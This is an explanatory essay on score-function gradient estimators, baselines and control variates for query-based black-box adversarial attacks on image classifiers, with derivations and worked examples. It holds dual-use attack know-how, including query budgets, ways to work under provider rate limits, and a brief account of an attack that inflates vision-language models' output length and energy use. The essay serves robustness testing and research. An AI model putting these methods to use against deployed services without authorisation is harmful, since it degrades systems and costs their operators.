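# Score-function gradient estimators with control variates for black-box adversarial attacks: how variance reduction helps and where it stops

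## Testing a model that returns answers but no gradients

A score-function gradient estimator estimates the slope of a function from its values alone. It evaluates the function at random points around a chosen centre and weights each point's displacement from the centre by the function's value there. On average, the weighted displacements point in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Testers use this method to check the robustness of machine-learning classifiers that return answers but give no access to their internals. The estimate is very noisy. Testers can reduce the noise with a control variate, which is a quantity with a known mean. They subtract it from the estimate and add its mean back, so the result varies less and stays correct on average. The simplest control variate is a baseline, a single number that they subtract from every function value.

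### Adversarial examples and access to the model

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a probability for each class. For Inception-v3, an image network that many of the experiments below attack, the list has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 entries. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires one particular wrong answer, which is much harder to get when there are a thousand classes.

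The size of a perturbation is commonly measured by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) capped the L-infinity norm at 0.05 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) set no cap and instead penalised larger perturbations by adding the squared L2 norm to the quantity being minimised. In high dimension, a perturbation can be small under one measure and large under the other. If all 268,203 entries move by 0.05, the L2 norm is about 25.9, whereas the untargeted ZOO attacks on Inception-v3 averaged about 1.2. Changing a single entry by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of only 0.5 but an L-infinity norm ten times the cap. We therefore can't infer much about an attack's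 success rate under one measure from its success rate under the other.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can use backpropagation to compute the exact gradient, a vector that gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input number. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the class probabilities or scores. In a label-only attack, which many papers call decision-based or hard-label, the attacker sees only the name of the winning class. Real services often fall between these levels. The Google Cloud Vision service that Ilyas and colleagues attacked returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not sum to one. Most of what follows assumes a score-based attack with all the probabilities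 available, and a "query" always means one input sent to the model together with the answer it returns.

### Turning a wrong answer into a loss

To follow a slope, the attacker needs a number that falls as the classifier comes closer to the desired mistake. Write pₖ(x) for the probability of class k at input x, and t for the target class. Cross-entropy, the loss that usually trains classifiers in the first place, is

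f(x) = −ln pₜ(x).

It is zero when the classifier is certain of the target and grows without limit as the target's probability shrinks. An untargeted attacker works the other way and pushes up the cross-entropy of the true class. The margin loss compares the target with its strongest rival:

f(x) = max over k ≠ t of ln pₖ(x) − ln pₜ(x).

This margin is negative exactly when the target class has the highest probability, which means the attack has succeeded. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the log-probability of the true class minus that of its strongest rival. Chen and colleagues also set a minimum for the loss, normally zero, so that once the attack succeeds, further confidence doesn't lower the loss and the remaining optimization steps can go toward shrinking the perturbation.

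In one of their examples, Inception-v3 gave a photograph of a bagel a probability of 97.0% for "bagel" and 1.15% for the runner-up, "guillotine". They chose "grand piano" as the target, which had a probability of 0.0006%. The cross-entropy for that target is −ln 0.000006, or 12.02, and the margin is ln 0.970 − ln 0.000006, or 11.99. For an untargeted attack, the margin is only 4.43, the gap in log-probability between bagel and guillotine. When the targeted attack succeeded, the grand piano had a little over 0.6% and the bagel about 0.6%. The margin had reached zero, but the cross-entropy was still about 5.1, so a tester cannot tell from cross-entropy alone whether the attack has worked.

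Taking logarithms makes changes in a small probability easier to detect. Some papers define the margin on plain probabilities, and by that definition the bagel starts at 0.969994. Doubling the probability of "grand piano", with the bagel's held fixed, lowers this margin only to 0.969988, a change that rounding could easily hide. With logarithms, the same doubling lowers the margin from 11.99 to 11.30. Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential to their attack because well-trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class.

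After choosing a loss, the attacker runs projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker gets the gradient at the current input, moves a small step downhill, and projects the result back inside the perturbation limit if it falls outside. The procedure is the same whether the gradient comes from backpropagation or from queries.

### Why test through queries, and what they cost

Some testers attack a model through queries because they have no other access to it. Companies serve many models remotely, so an outside auditor sees only the answers. But testers who hold the full model use query attacks too. Some defences spoil the gradient that backpropagation computes, which stops white-box attacks without making the classifier's decisions more robust. Query attacks don't use that gradient, so they offer a separate check, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommend theirs as a simple first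 step in evaluating new defences.

This check can also mislead, because a defender can tamper with the scores as well. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that keeps the model's top answer intact and adjusts the other probabilities so that a gradient estimated from them points in the wrong direction. When a score-based attack fails against such a system, the failure may be due more to the altered probabilities than to the robustness of the underlying classifier.

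Other models have no useful gradient for anyone. The output of a decision tree stays constant until some input crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, call gradient estimation "illogical" for non-differentiable models, and they regard the use of differentiable approximations as an open question. That seems right for methods that compare two nearly identical inputs, since the difference will almost always be zero. It is too strong for a method that averages over wider random displacements. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 when a feature passes 0.3. Its average over a bell-shaped spread of inputs is a smooth ramp, and a ramp has a slope. (Far from any threshold the ramp is flat too, so the spread has to be wide enough to reach one.)

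In *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization*, Jang, Cho and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree-based classifier of hospital patients' vital signs with 42 input features. All nine methods they compared, most of which estimate gradients by this kind of averaging, succeeded on every input. That success rate somewhat overstates how well the methods did, because the mean L-infinity perturbation ranged from 0.57 to 1.24, so some needed changes about twice as large as others. Still, estimated gradients were clearly useful against a model that has none of its own.

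All of this uses queries, which are scarce. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Clarifai's image-moderation service charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries cost about $2,400. Providers also limit the rate. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite a ceiling of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's vision service in 2019, and point out that a provider may treat a burst of near-identical inputs as fraud and block it. Suya and colleagues note that these limits don't apply in a few settings, such as when the attacker has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware. Each query still takes computing time in those settings.

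Papers therefore state a query budget, Q, and count an attack as a failure if it has not succeeded within Q queries. The attacker must divide this budget between taking more steps and estimating the gradient more precisely at each step. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per gradient estimate, so their median successful attack of 11,550 queries took 231 steps. With 500 queries per estimate, the same total would have allowed only 23 steps, each in a steadier direction. Control variates are appealing because they reuse answers the attacker already has, which could steady each estimate without reducing the number of steps.

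### From REINFORCE to image classifiers

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of learning rules called REINFORCE for networks whose units choose their outputs at random and then receive a reward. Each weight changes in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen output. Williams proved that this product is correct on average for any baseline that does not depend on the chosen output, but acknowledged that the proof gives no basis for choosing among baselines. Adversarial attacks started with finite differences. In the ZOO attack of 2017, Chen and colleagues moved one input entry up and down and took the difference in the loss. Estimating a full gradient of Inception-v3 this way requires two queries for each of 268,203 entries, or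 536,406 in total, which would cost nearly $1,300 at the Clarifai price. They therefore updated only 128 entries at a time and at first searched over low-resolution perturbations. A year later, Ilyas and colleagues replaced single entries with random directions that change every entry at once. They took the technique from evolution strategies, optimisation methods that try out a population of random variations around the current point. When the variations are normally distributed, the formula is the one Williams had derived. Their targeted attacks succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, and they reported needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks.

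That last figure needs caution. Ilyas and colleagues say in the same paper that they offer no direct comparison with ZOO, because the two attacks use different norms and ZOO runs to a fixed budget. ZOO first got the bagel image classified as a grand piano at iteration 15,227. At 128 entries per iteration and two queries per entry, that is about 3.9 million queries, some 340 times the later attack's median of 11,550. This rough calculation supports the claim's order of magnitude, but it compares one image, which Chen and colleagues had picked for its difficulty, with the median of a thousand random ones, under a different perturbation limit.

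Some attacks now need fewer queries than these results report. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes score-based attacks that succeed with only dozens of queries. The best known of these, Square Attack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It proposes a change and keeps it if the loss falls. Suya and colleagues found that such methods tend to do better under a fixed perturbation limit, especially in L-infinity, while gradient estimation does better when the aim is to find the smallest perturbation that fools a neural network. Work on the estimators has continued, and some of it returns to their origins in reinforcement learning. The title of *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) links optimisation from function values alone ("zeroth-order") to the branch of reinforcement learning that grew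 out of Williams's rule.

### Mean, variance and second moment

The gradient estimate depends on which random directions the attacker draws, so it is a random vector. Three quantities describe how good the estimate is.

Its mean is the vector that the attacker would get by averaging over endlessly many repetitions. If the mean equals the gradient that the attacker is after, the estimate is unbiased: wrong each time, perhaps, but wrong in no consistent direction. Its variance is the average squared distance between a single estimate and the mean. (For a vector this adds up the variances of all the entries, and some authors call it the total variance.) Its second moment is the average squared length of the estimate itself. The three fit together in a way that later arguments use constantly:

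second moment = variance + squared length of the mean.

*Collective is different* (2025), a study of self-organised patterning that relies on the same kind of estimator, uses this identity to find the baseline that minimises variance.

Suppose the estimate is (4, 0) half the time and (0, 2) the other half. The mean is (2, 1), with squared length 4 + 1 = 5. Each estimate differs from the mean by 2 in the first entry and 1 in the second, so the variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The second moment is the average of the squared lengths 16 and 4, which is 10. This equals the squared length of the mean plus the variance.

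Averaging independent estimates does not change the mean, but it divides the variance by the number of estimates. In the example, averaging five estimates reduces the variance to 1 and the second moment to 6. Averaging cannot reduce the second moment below 5, the squared length of the true gradient.

In real attacks, the variance of the gradient estimate is usually much larger than the squared length of its mean. If it is 100 times as large, a single estimate is typically about ten times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of that length is in irrelevant directions. A baseline that does not depend on the random directions does not change the mean, so any reduction in the second moment reduces the variance by the same amount.

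## Building a gradient estimate from query responses

An attacker who sees only loss values can't differentiate the loss f, but can use those values to estimate the gradient of f's average over random inputs near the current one. This average differs slightly from f, the function the attacker cares about.

### The smoothed loss and its gradient

Let x be the current input, with d entries, and let u be a random direction whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The perturbed inputs x + σu form a bell-shaped cloud around x. Their distribution is the search distribution, and its standard deviation in each entry, σ, is the smoothing radius. The smoothed loss is the average of f over the cloud:

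F(x) = E[f(x + σu)],

where E stands for the average over u. To find the slope of F, write π(y | x) for the density of the search distribution at the point y when its centre is x. Then

∇F(x) = ∇ ∫ f(y) π(y | x) dy

= ∫ f(y) ∇π(y | x) dy

= ∫ f(y) π(y | x) ∇ln π(y | x) dy

= E[f(y) ∇ln π(y | x)].

The second line moves the derivative inside the integral. Since x appears only in the density, we never differentiate f, so the method needs no access to the model's internals. The third line uses the identity ∇ln π = ∇π / π, rearranged as ∇π = π ∇ln π. The result is again an average over the search distribution, so we can approximate it by sampling.

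The factor ∇ln π(y | x) is the score function. (The name has nothing to do with the class scores that a classifier returns.) For the Gaussian cloud, ln π(y | x) equals −‖y − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (y − x)/σ². Substituting y = x + σu turns this into u/σ. The gradient of the smoothed loss is therefore E[f(x + σu) u/σ], and with N sampled directions the estimate is

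g = (1/N) Σ f(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ/σ.

A linear loss shows why this works. If f(x + σu) = c + σ(a·u), where a is the true gradient, each term of the sum is cu/σ + (a·u)u. The first part averages to zero because u and −u are equally likely, and the second averages to a because the entries of u are uncorrelated and have variance one.

### Three queries by hand

Take a loss with two inputs, f = 5 + 3x₁ − x₂, at the origin, with σ = 0.1. The true gradient is (3, −1). Three convenient directions give these terms:

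| Direction u | Queried input | Loss | Loss × u/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 5.3 | (53, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 4.9 | (0, 49) |
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 5.2 | (52, 52) |

The terms sum to (105, 101), so the estimate is (35, 33.7). It is about fifteen times as long as the true gradient and has the wrong sign in its second entry. All of this error comes from the sample, in which the constant 5 multiplies directions that do not sum to zero. Smoothing adds none, since a linear loss has the same gradient after smoothing.

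The estimate is still of some use. If the attacker moves each entry by 0.01 against the sign of its estimate, both entries fall and the loss drops by 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. With the correct signs, it would drop by 0.04.

### The attack loop

One step of a basic attack goes as follows:

1. Sample N fresh directions u₁, …, u_N.
2. Query the model at each x + σuᵢ and turn the returned probabilities into a loss.
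3. Weight each direction by its loss divided by σ.
4. Average the weighted directions to get g.
5. Step downhill from x to x − ηg, where η is the step size.
6. Project the new input back into the perturbation limit around the original image and into the valid pixel range, then repeat from there unless the attack has succeeded.

Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001 and replaced ηg with η times the sign of each entry of g, so every pixel moved by 0.01 at each step. Under their L-infinity cap of 0.05, a pixel that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit in five steps. Projection moves any pixel more than 0.05 from its original value back to the edge of the allowed interval. Using only the signs makes the length of g irrelevant, which helps when the estimate is fifteen times too long, but a pixel whose entry in g has the wrong sign still moves in the wrong direction.

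Two details matter when reimplementing this attack. The attack's population of 50 consists of 25 directions and their mirror images, but the printed pseudocode makes two queries in each of its n passes, so setting n = 50 would double the number of queries per step. The pseudocode also estimates the gradient of the target class's probability, which an attacker wants to raise, but the update rule subtracts this estimate. The update is correct only if the estimated gradient is that of a loss or of the negative probability.

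The loop works with any number that the attacker can compute from an answer. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to vision-language models, which take an image and produce text, to make them write longer outputs and so use more computing power. Part of the objective is the length of the output, a whole number with no useful derivative. The attack steps uphill to increase the objective. If the L2 norm of the perturbation exceeds a cap, the attack scales the whole perturbation down to meet it, then clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping last is safe because it can only move a pixel closer to its original valid value.

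On one model, Flamingo, with MS-COCO photographs, output length grew by 128%, response time by 106% and energy use by 115%. The paper's abstract gives the 128% as the increase in computational cost, but the results give it as the increase in output length. The attack also needs the service to return token probabilities as well as text, because the rest of the objective uses them.

### What a small or large σ costs

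The estimate g is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed loss, but generally biased for the gradient of the loss itself. Gao and Sener (2022) state this distinction in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search*, whereas Ilyas and colleagues call their estimator unbiased without specifying which gradient they mean.

For the cubic f(x) = x³, averaging over the cloud gives F(x) = x³ + 3σ²x, whose slope is 3x² + 3σ². The true slope is 3x², so the smoothing bias is 3σ² everywhere. At x = 0 the original curve is flat, but with σ = 0.1 the estimated slope averages 0.03. A quadratic has no such bias, because averaging only adds a constant to it.

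A smaller σ reduces the bias but magnifies any error in the answers, since the estimator divides by σ. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the two effects together. Let L be the most that the true gradient can change per unit of distance, and let ε be the largest error in any loss value. The gradient of the smoothed loss then differs from the true gradient by at most

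√d (Lσ + ε/σ).

The bound is smallest at σ = √(ε/L). With L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the best radius is 0.01 and the bound is 0.02√d. A radius ten times larger or ten times smaller raises it to 0.101√d. These are worst cases, and the formula assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which is not strictly true of networks made of piecewise-linear units. I would use the formula more to understand the trade-off between large and small radii than to choose an exact radius, particularly because a tester with only query access rarely knows L.

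Small σ also causes a problem for the plain estimator when every answer is exact. Berahas and colleagues note that the estimator's variance grows without bound as σ goes to zero. For the bagel photograph above, a cross-entropy of 12.02 and a σ of 0.001 give every direction a weight of about 12,020, whether it points uphill or downhill. In the three-query example, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the estimate from (35, 33.7) to (335, 333.7), while raising it to 1 gives (5, 3.7). Raising σ adds no bias in that example only because the loss is linear.

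Image formats can also limit how small σ can usefully be. Many files store each colour in 256 levels, 1/255 apart, so a σ of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level. If a service accepts only such files, a pixel that starts on a level is rounded back to it unless its standard normal draw exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, which happens about 5% of the time. The other pixels reach the model unchanged, so the estimator weights directions that the attacker didn't test.

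A large σ has the opposite problem, because the queries then sample inputs far from the one under attack. With σ = 0.05, equal to the cap in the Inception-v3 experiments, about 32% of the entries in each queried image lie more than 0.05 from the centre. But σ can't be too small if the model has flat regions. In the earlier example, where the output jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.3, the smoothed slope at an input of 0 is 0.81 with σ = 0.3 and 0.044 with σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.03 it is below 10⁻²⁰, so no realistic number of queries would detect it.

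Removing the bias does not require shrinking σ to zero. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, start from a finite difference, the change in the loss over a step divided by the length of the step. They add a correction for moving to a smaller step, then another for a still smaller step, and so on. The infinite sum equals the true slope. They compute only one correction, picked at random, and divide it by the probability of picking it, so the estimate still equals the true slope on average.

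For x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3, a forward difference with a step of ½ gives 4.75. If the steps halve each time and we pick the nth correction with probability 1/2ⁿ, the corrected estimate is 2.875 half the time, 3.0625 a quarter of the time, 3.15625 an eighth of the time, and so on, with an average of exactly 3.

This construction uses up to four queries per direction. Ma and Huang also give versions that use three, two or one. The one-query version can have infinite variance because it divides whole loss values, rather than differences between them, by ever smaller steps and probabilities. The others have finite variance when the attacker chooses the steps and probabilities well.

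Removing the bias probably helps attacks only a little. The theory assumes exact query responses, but very short steps amplify rounding errors in real ones. The noise from the random directions also remains, and its variance is still of the order of d times the squared length of the gradient.

That noise also weakens a guarantee given for some attacks. Ilyas and colleagues state that, as σ goes to zero, the squared length of the estimated gradient stays close to that of the true one, given a number of directions that does not depend on d. Wang and colleagues repeat this guarantee for their own method. The statement is true of the list of N measured slopes, suitably scaled, but not of the vector the attacker builds from them. Gao and Sener calculated that the expected squared error of that vector approaches (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient, even when the estimator subtracts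 f(x) from every loss. With N = 25 and d = 268,203, that factor is about 10,700.

### Other search distributions

The derivation uses the Gaussian only to calculate the score. Jang and colleagues allow any smooth, symmetric, single-peaked density p, applied to each entry separately. If z is the displacement of an entry divided by σ, the score for that entry is −p′(z)/(σp(z)). The Gaussian gives z/σ. The logistic distribution gives tanh(z/2)/σ, which never exceeds 1/σ. Student's t, which has heavier tails controlled by ν, gives (ν + 1)z/(σ(ν + z²)). The magnitude of this score rises and then falls as z moves away from zero, so the most extreme displacements receive less weight than moderate ones.

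| Density | σ × score at z = 1 | at z = 3 | at z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Logistic | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |

Jang and colleagues favour heavy-tailed distributions because these place more queries at distant inputs. The case for heavy tails rests on that reach, since at equal variance they do not lower Jang and colleagues' bound on the second moment of the estimate. The bound is proportional to the average squared score, which at σ = 1 is 1 for the Gaussian, 1/3 for the logistic and 2/3 for Student's t with ν = 3. The last two values are lower only because, at the same σ, the logistic has 3.29 times the Gaussian's variance and Student's t has three times. After rescaling to equal variance, they become 1.10 and 2, both worse than the Gaussian's 1.

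Directions of fixed length need a different formula. If u is uniform on the unit sphere, it has no density over the whole space, and so no score in the sense above. The estimator multiplies by d instead, as Berahas and colleagues set out:

g = (d/N) Σ f(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ/σ.

The factor d is needed because the squared entries of a unit vector sum to one, so they average 1/d. This version estimates the gradient of f averaged over a solid ball of radius σ. Here σ is the total distance moved, whereas a Gaussian perturbation has a typical length of σ√d. For an Inception-v3 image, a Gaussian σ of 0.001 corresponds to a sphere of radius 0.52, so σ can't be copied directly from one kind of attack to the other.

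Gao and Sener also tried directions whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. These directions reduce the error slightly, but Gao and Sener say it is unknown whether the resulting estimate is the gradient of any smoothed loss.

### The usual estimator is REINFORCE with a baseline

Most attacks do not use the plain average. A common alternative, the forward-difference estimator, spends one extra query on x itself and subtracts the answer from every loss:

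g = (1/N) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)] uᵢ/σ.

The bracketed difference divided by σ is usually explained as an approximation to the slope of f along uᵢ. Subtracting f(x) doesn't change the mean of the estimate, because f(x)uᵢ averages to zero, and it keeps the variance from growing without bound as σ shrinks.

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu and colleagues derive the same formula from reinforcement learning. An agent takes a single action, which is to draw an input y from a Gaussian centred on x, and incurs the loss f(y). The Gaussian is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and x is the parameter that learning adjusts.

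Their first theorem is that the agent's expected cost equals the smoothed loss F. Substituting y = x + σu into the average of f(y) over the policy proves this, because it gives E[f(x + σu)], the definition of F.

The second theorem concerns the estimators. REINFORCE with a baseline b estimates the gradient of the expected cost as

(1/N) Σ [f(yᵢ) − b] (yᵢ − x)/σ².

If yᵢ = x + σuᵢ and b = f(x), the last factor becomes uᵢ/σ. The expression then equals the forward-difference estimator on every sample, not just on average.

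A third theorem extends a much weaker form of the match to directions drawn from the unit sphere or along single coordinates, where it holds only up to a scale factor. This factor is the Gaussian's density divided by that of the other distribution, and it is very small in high dimension. For the sphere with d = 100 and σ = 0.1, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷. Qiu and colleagues compensate by adjusting the step size. The division is only formal, because a Gaussian almost never produces a point exactly on a given sphere. The sphere estimator remains unbiased for the gradient of its own smoothed loss, but the theorem does not make it unbiased for the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed loss.

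Gao and Sener published part of this connection in 2022, when they presented the forward difference as a control variate, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as previously unrecognised. Qiu and colleagues add the explicit identification of f(x) with a REINFORCE baseline, which makes the extra query for f(x) optional. The calculus explanation requires f(x) as the reference point for a slope, whereas Williams's proof for REINFORCE allows any baseline that does not depend on the sampled direction. Qiu and colleagues' own algorithm replaces f(x) with an average of recent losses and also reuses old queries.

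## Why subtracting a baseline lowers the second moment

The forward-difference estimator subtracts f(x) from every loss, but other baselines may work as well or better. To compare them, let S be the score function, which is u/σ for a Gaussian search distribution, and h the number that multiplies it without a baseline. In most attacks h is the loss f(x + σu), but some attacks transform the loss first and use the transformed value as h. With a baseline b, each query contributes (h − b)S to the estimate.

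### The mean stays the same

The score averages to zero because a density always integrates to one:

E[S] = ∫ π ∇ln π dy = ∫ ∇π dy = ∇ ∫ π dy = ∇1 = 0.

If b is independent of the sampled direction, the average of b times S is the product of their averages, so

E[(h − b)S] = E[hS] − E[b] E[S] = E[hS].

The baseline can be random and can come from the losses of earlier steps or of other queries in the same step, as long as it is independent of the direction it multiplies. Seung, Lee and Ko (2025) state the same condition in *Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-Tuning*. A baseline that includes the query's own loss violates this condition. In the extreme case b = h, every contribution is zero and the estimate carries no information. Subtracting the average of all N losses in the step also violates it, but Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy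 Gradient Estimation* that the result is only an unbiased estimate multiplied by (N − 1)/N, which a slightly larger step size offsets.

The control variate here is bS. Its mean is zero, so there is nothing to add back, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model to use it. *Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi et al., 2017) states that subtracting a control variate lowers the variance if it is positively correlated with the original estimate. This is true only if the control variate isn't too large, and for a baseline we can calculate the exact limit.

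### A parabola in the baseline

Because the mean is fixed, it is enough to minimise the second moment. Let M(b) be the second moment of one query's contribution. Expanding the square gives

M(b) = E[(h − b)²‖S‖²]

= E[h²‖S‖²] − 2b E[h‖S‖²] + b² E[‖S‖²].

The three expectations don't depend on b, so M is a parabola that opens upwards. Its slope is zero at

b* = E[h‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²].

Han and Hu credit this baseline to a 2004 paper by Greensmith and colleagues. Papers on language models have since rederived it, including *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) and *KL for a KL* (2026).

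Completing the square shows what a wrong baseline costs:

M(b) = M(b*) + (b − b*)² E[‖S‖²].

For a Gaussian, E[‖S‖²] is d/σ², so a baseline that misses b* by δ adds δ²d/σ² to the second moment. The sign of δ doesn't matter, so a baseline of 2b* gives the same second moment as no baseline, and one of 3b* adds four times as much as using no baseline. Even at 3b*, the control variate bS is positively correlated with hS, so positive correlation alone doesn't guarantee an improvement. If b is random, the average of δ² replaces δ². Jang and colleagues use this to bound the increase in the second moment from estimating b* with a finite number of queries.

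The baseline b* is an average of h that weights each query by ‖S‖², the squared length of its score vector. It equals the ordinary average only when h is uncorrelated with ‖S‖². Han and Hu warn that the two averages may differ greatly in language model training, because longer responses have longer score vectors and length tends to correlate with reward. In Gaussian attacks on images, the two averages are nearly equal. The squared length of u has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so for d = 3,072 the standard deviation is only about 2.6% of the mean. As a result, b* differs from the average loss by at most about 0.026 standard deviations of the loss.

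Using the average loss in place of b* then adds at most about 2/d of the second moment that remains. This is 0.07% for 3,072 inputs and about 5% for the 42 inputs of the patient data in Jang and colleagues' experiments. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu and colleagues call the average near-optimal for the Gaussian case and prove that it is exactly optimal for directions on the unit sphere, where the weights are equal because all directions have the same length.

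An attacker could also give each input entry its own baseline. For entry j, the best choice is E[hSⱼ²]/E[Sⱼ²]. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) considers this for an optimiser that also learns the shape of its search distribution, but recommends one baseline for each group of parameters, partly because separate baselines for correlated parameters can make the estimates unreliable. Separate baselines would gain little in the attacks here, because all d of them are equal if the loss is linear over the cloud of perturbed inputs.

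The second moment matters because it limits how far an attacker can safely step. Suppose that the gradient of the smoothed loss F changes by at most L per unit of distance. A step of size η along a one-query estimate then changes F, on average, by at most

−η‖∇F‖² + ½Lη²M(b).

The first part comes from moving downhill, and the second is the most that curvature can take away from that decrease for a step of that average squared length. At the best step size, ‖∇F‖²/(L M(b)), the guaranteed decrease is ‖∇F‖⁴/(2L M(b)), so halving the second moment doubles it. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) defines an optimal baseline by the second moment partly because convergence results for stochastic gradient descent depend directly on that moment. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that keep only the sign of each entry, such as the one by Ilyas and colleagues, although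 less noise should still make more of the signs correct.

### The fraction that a perfect baseline removes

At b*, the second moment falls from M(0) to (1 − R²)M(0), where

R² = (E[h‖S‖²])² / (E[h²‖S‖²] E[‖S‖²]).

This is the definition that Jang and colleagues use. (Their tables of attack results also report a "mean R²", but that measures how closely the perturbed input resembles the original.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps R² between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if h is constant, in which case the true gradient is zero and the baseline removes the entire second moment.

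Jang and colleagues describe R² as measuring the alignment between the size of the score and the transformed objective. For a Gaussian in high dimension, that description is somewhat misleading. The score has nearly the same length for every query, so its length cancels and

R² ≈ (E[h])² / E[h²].

R² then measures how far the average of h lies from zero relative to its spread. Adding 100 to every loss changes neither the attack nor the estimate with a perfect baseline, but it makes the estimate without a baseline much worse, so R² rises towards 1. A high R² is therefore a good reason to use a baseline, but it does not measure how accurate the resulting estimate is.

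### Offset and directional noise

To see what remains, take a loss that is linear over the cloud, with value c at the centre and true gradient a, as in the earlier derivation: h = c + σ(a·u). One query contributes

(h − b)S = (c − b)u/σ + (a·u)u.

Its squared length has three parts:

(c − b)²‖u‖²/σ² + 2(c − b)(a·u)‖u‖²/σ + (a·u)²‖u‖².

The first averages to d(c − b)²/σ², because ‖u‖² averages d. The middle part changes sign when u does, so it averages to zero. For the last part, turn the axes so that a points along the first one. Then we need ‖a‖² times the average of u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²). The fourth power of a standard normal variable averages 3 and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, which makes (d + 2)‖a‖². Subtracting the squared length of the mean, ‖a‖², leaves the variance:

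d(c − b)²/σ² + (d + 1)‖a‖².

The first term is the offset term, which comes from the gap between the baseline and the loss at the centre. The second, the directional term, contains neither b nor σ, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect it. Averaging N independent contributions with a fixed baseline divides both terms by N.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Suppose that the loss is 2, which for cross-entropy means that the target has a probability of 13.5%. Let σ be 0.01 and the gradient have length 1. Without a baseline, the offset term is

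3,072 × 2² / 0.01² = 122,880,000,

and the directional term is 3,073. The offset term is about 40,000 times as large. A perfect baseline, b = 2, removes all of it and none of the 3,073.

The losses in this cloud have a standard deviation of σ‖a‖ = 0.01, so nearly all of them lie between 1.97 and 2.03. Only their small deviations from 2 distinguish uphill from downhill, but the plain estimator multiplies each direction by the full loss. A one-query estimate is therefore typically about 11,000 times as long as the true gradient, compared with 55 times with the perfect baseline. Without a baseline, an attacker would need 40,000 times as many queries to reach the same variance by averaging alone.

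In this example R² is 0.999975, so subtracting the baseline removes 99.9975% of the second moment. The remaining variance is still more than three thousand times the squared length of the gradient. Averaging 30 queries, the number that Jang and colleagues used per step, reduces it to about 102 times the squared length, which makes the error in the estimate about ten times as long as the gradient.

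No constant baseline can reduce this remainder, because it comes from the random direction u. A query measures the slope a·u along u, where a is the gradient, but the estimator moves along all of u, which is nearly all perpendicular to a. In 3,072 dimensions, u has a typical length of 55, and its component along a has a typical size of 1. To cancel some of the perpendicular movement, the attacker needs a control variate that changes with u, which requires a guess at the gradient.

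The directional term has appeared before as the factor (d + 1)/N that Gao and Sener calculated for the forward difference. Tang, Choromanski and Kucukelbir (2019), in *Variance Reduction for Evolutionary Strategies via Structured Control Variates*, give the same expression for a linear reward. Their estimator includes the reward at the centre, but their variance formula omits the offset term that this value creates. The formula is therefore right only if the reward at the centre is zero or a baseline has cancelled it. In practice they subtract the average return, which they interpret as a baseline, so the formula fits their practice better than the estimator they state it for.

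Tang and colleagues also calculated the effect of making the N directions perpendicular to one another. With exact answers, the directional term falls from (d + 1)‖a‖²/N to (d + 2 − N)‖a‖²/N. For 30 directions in 3,072 dimensions, the reduction is less than 1%. It becomes large only when N is a sizeable fraction of d, which few query budgets allow. Perpendicular directions do not reduce the offset term.

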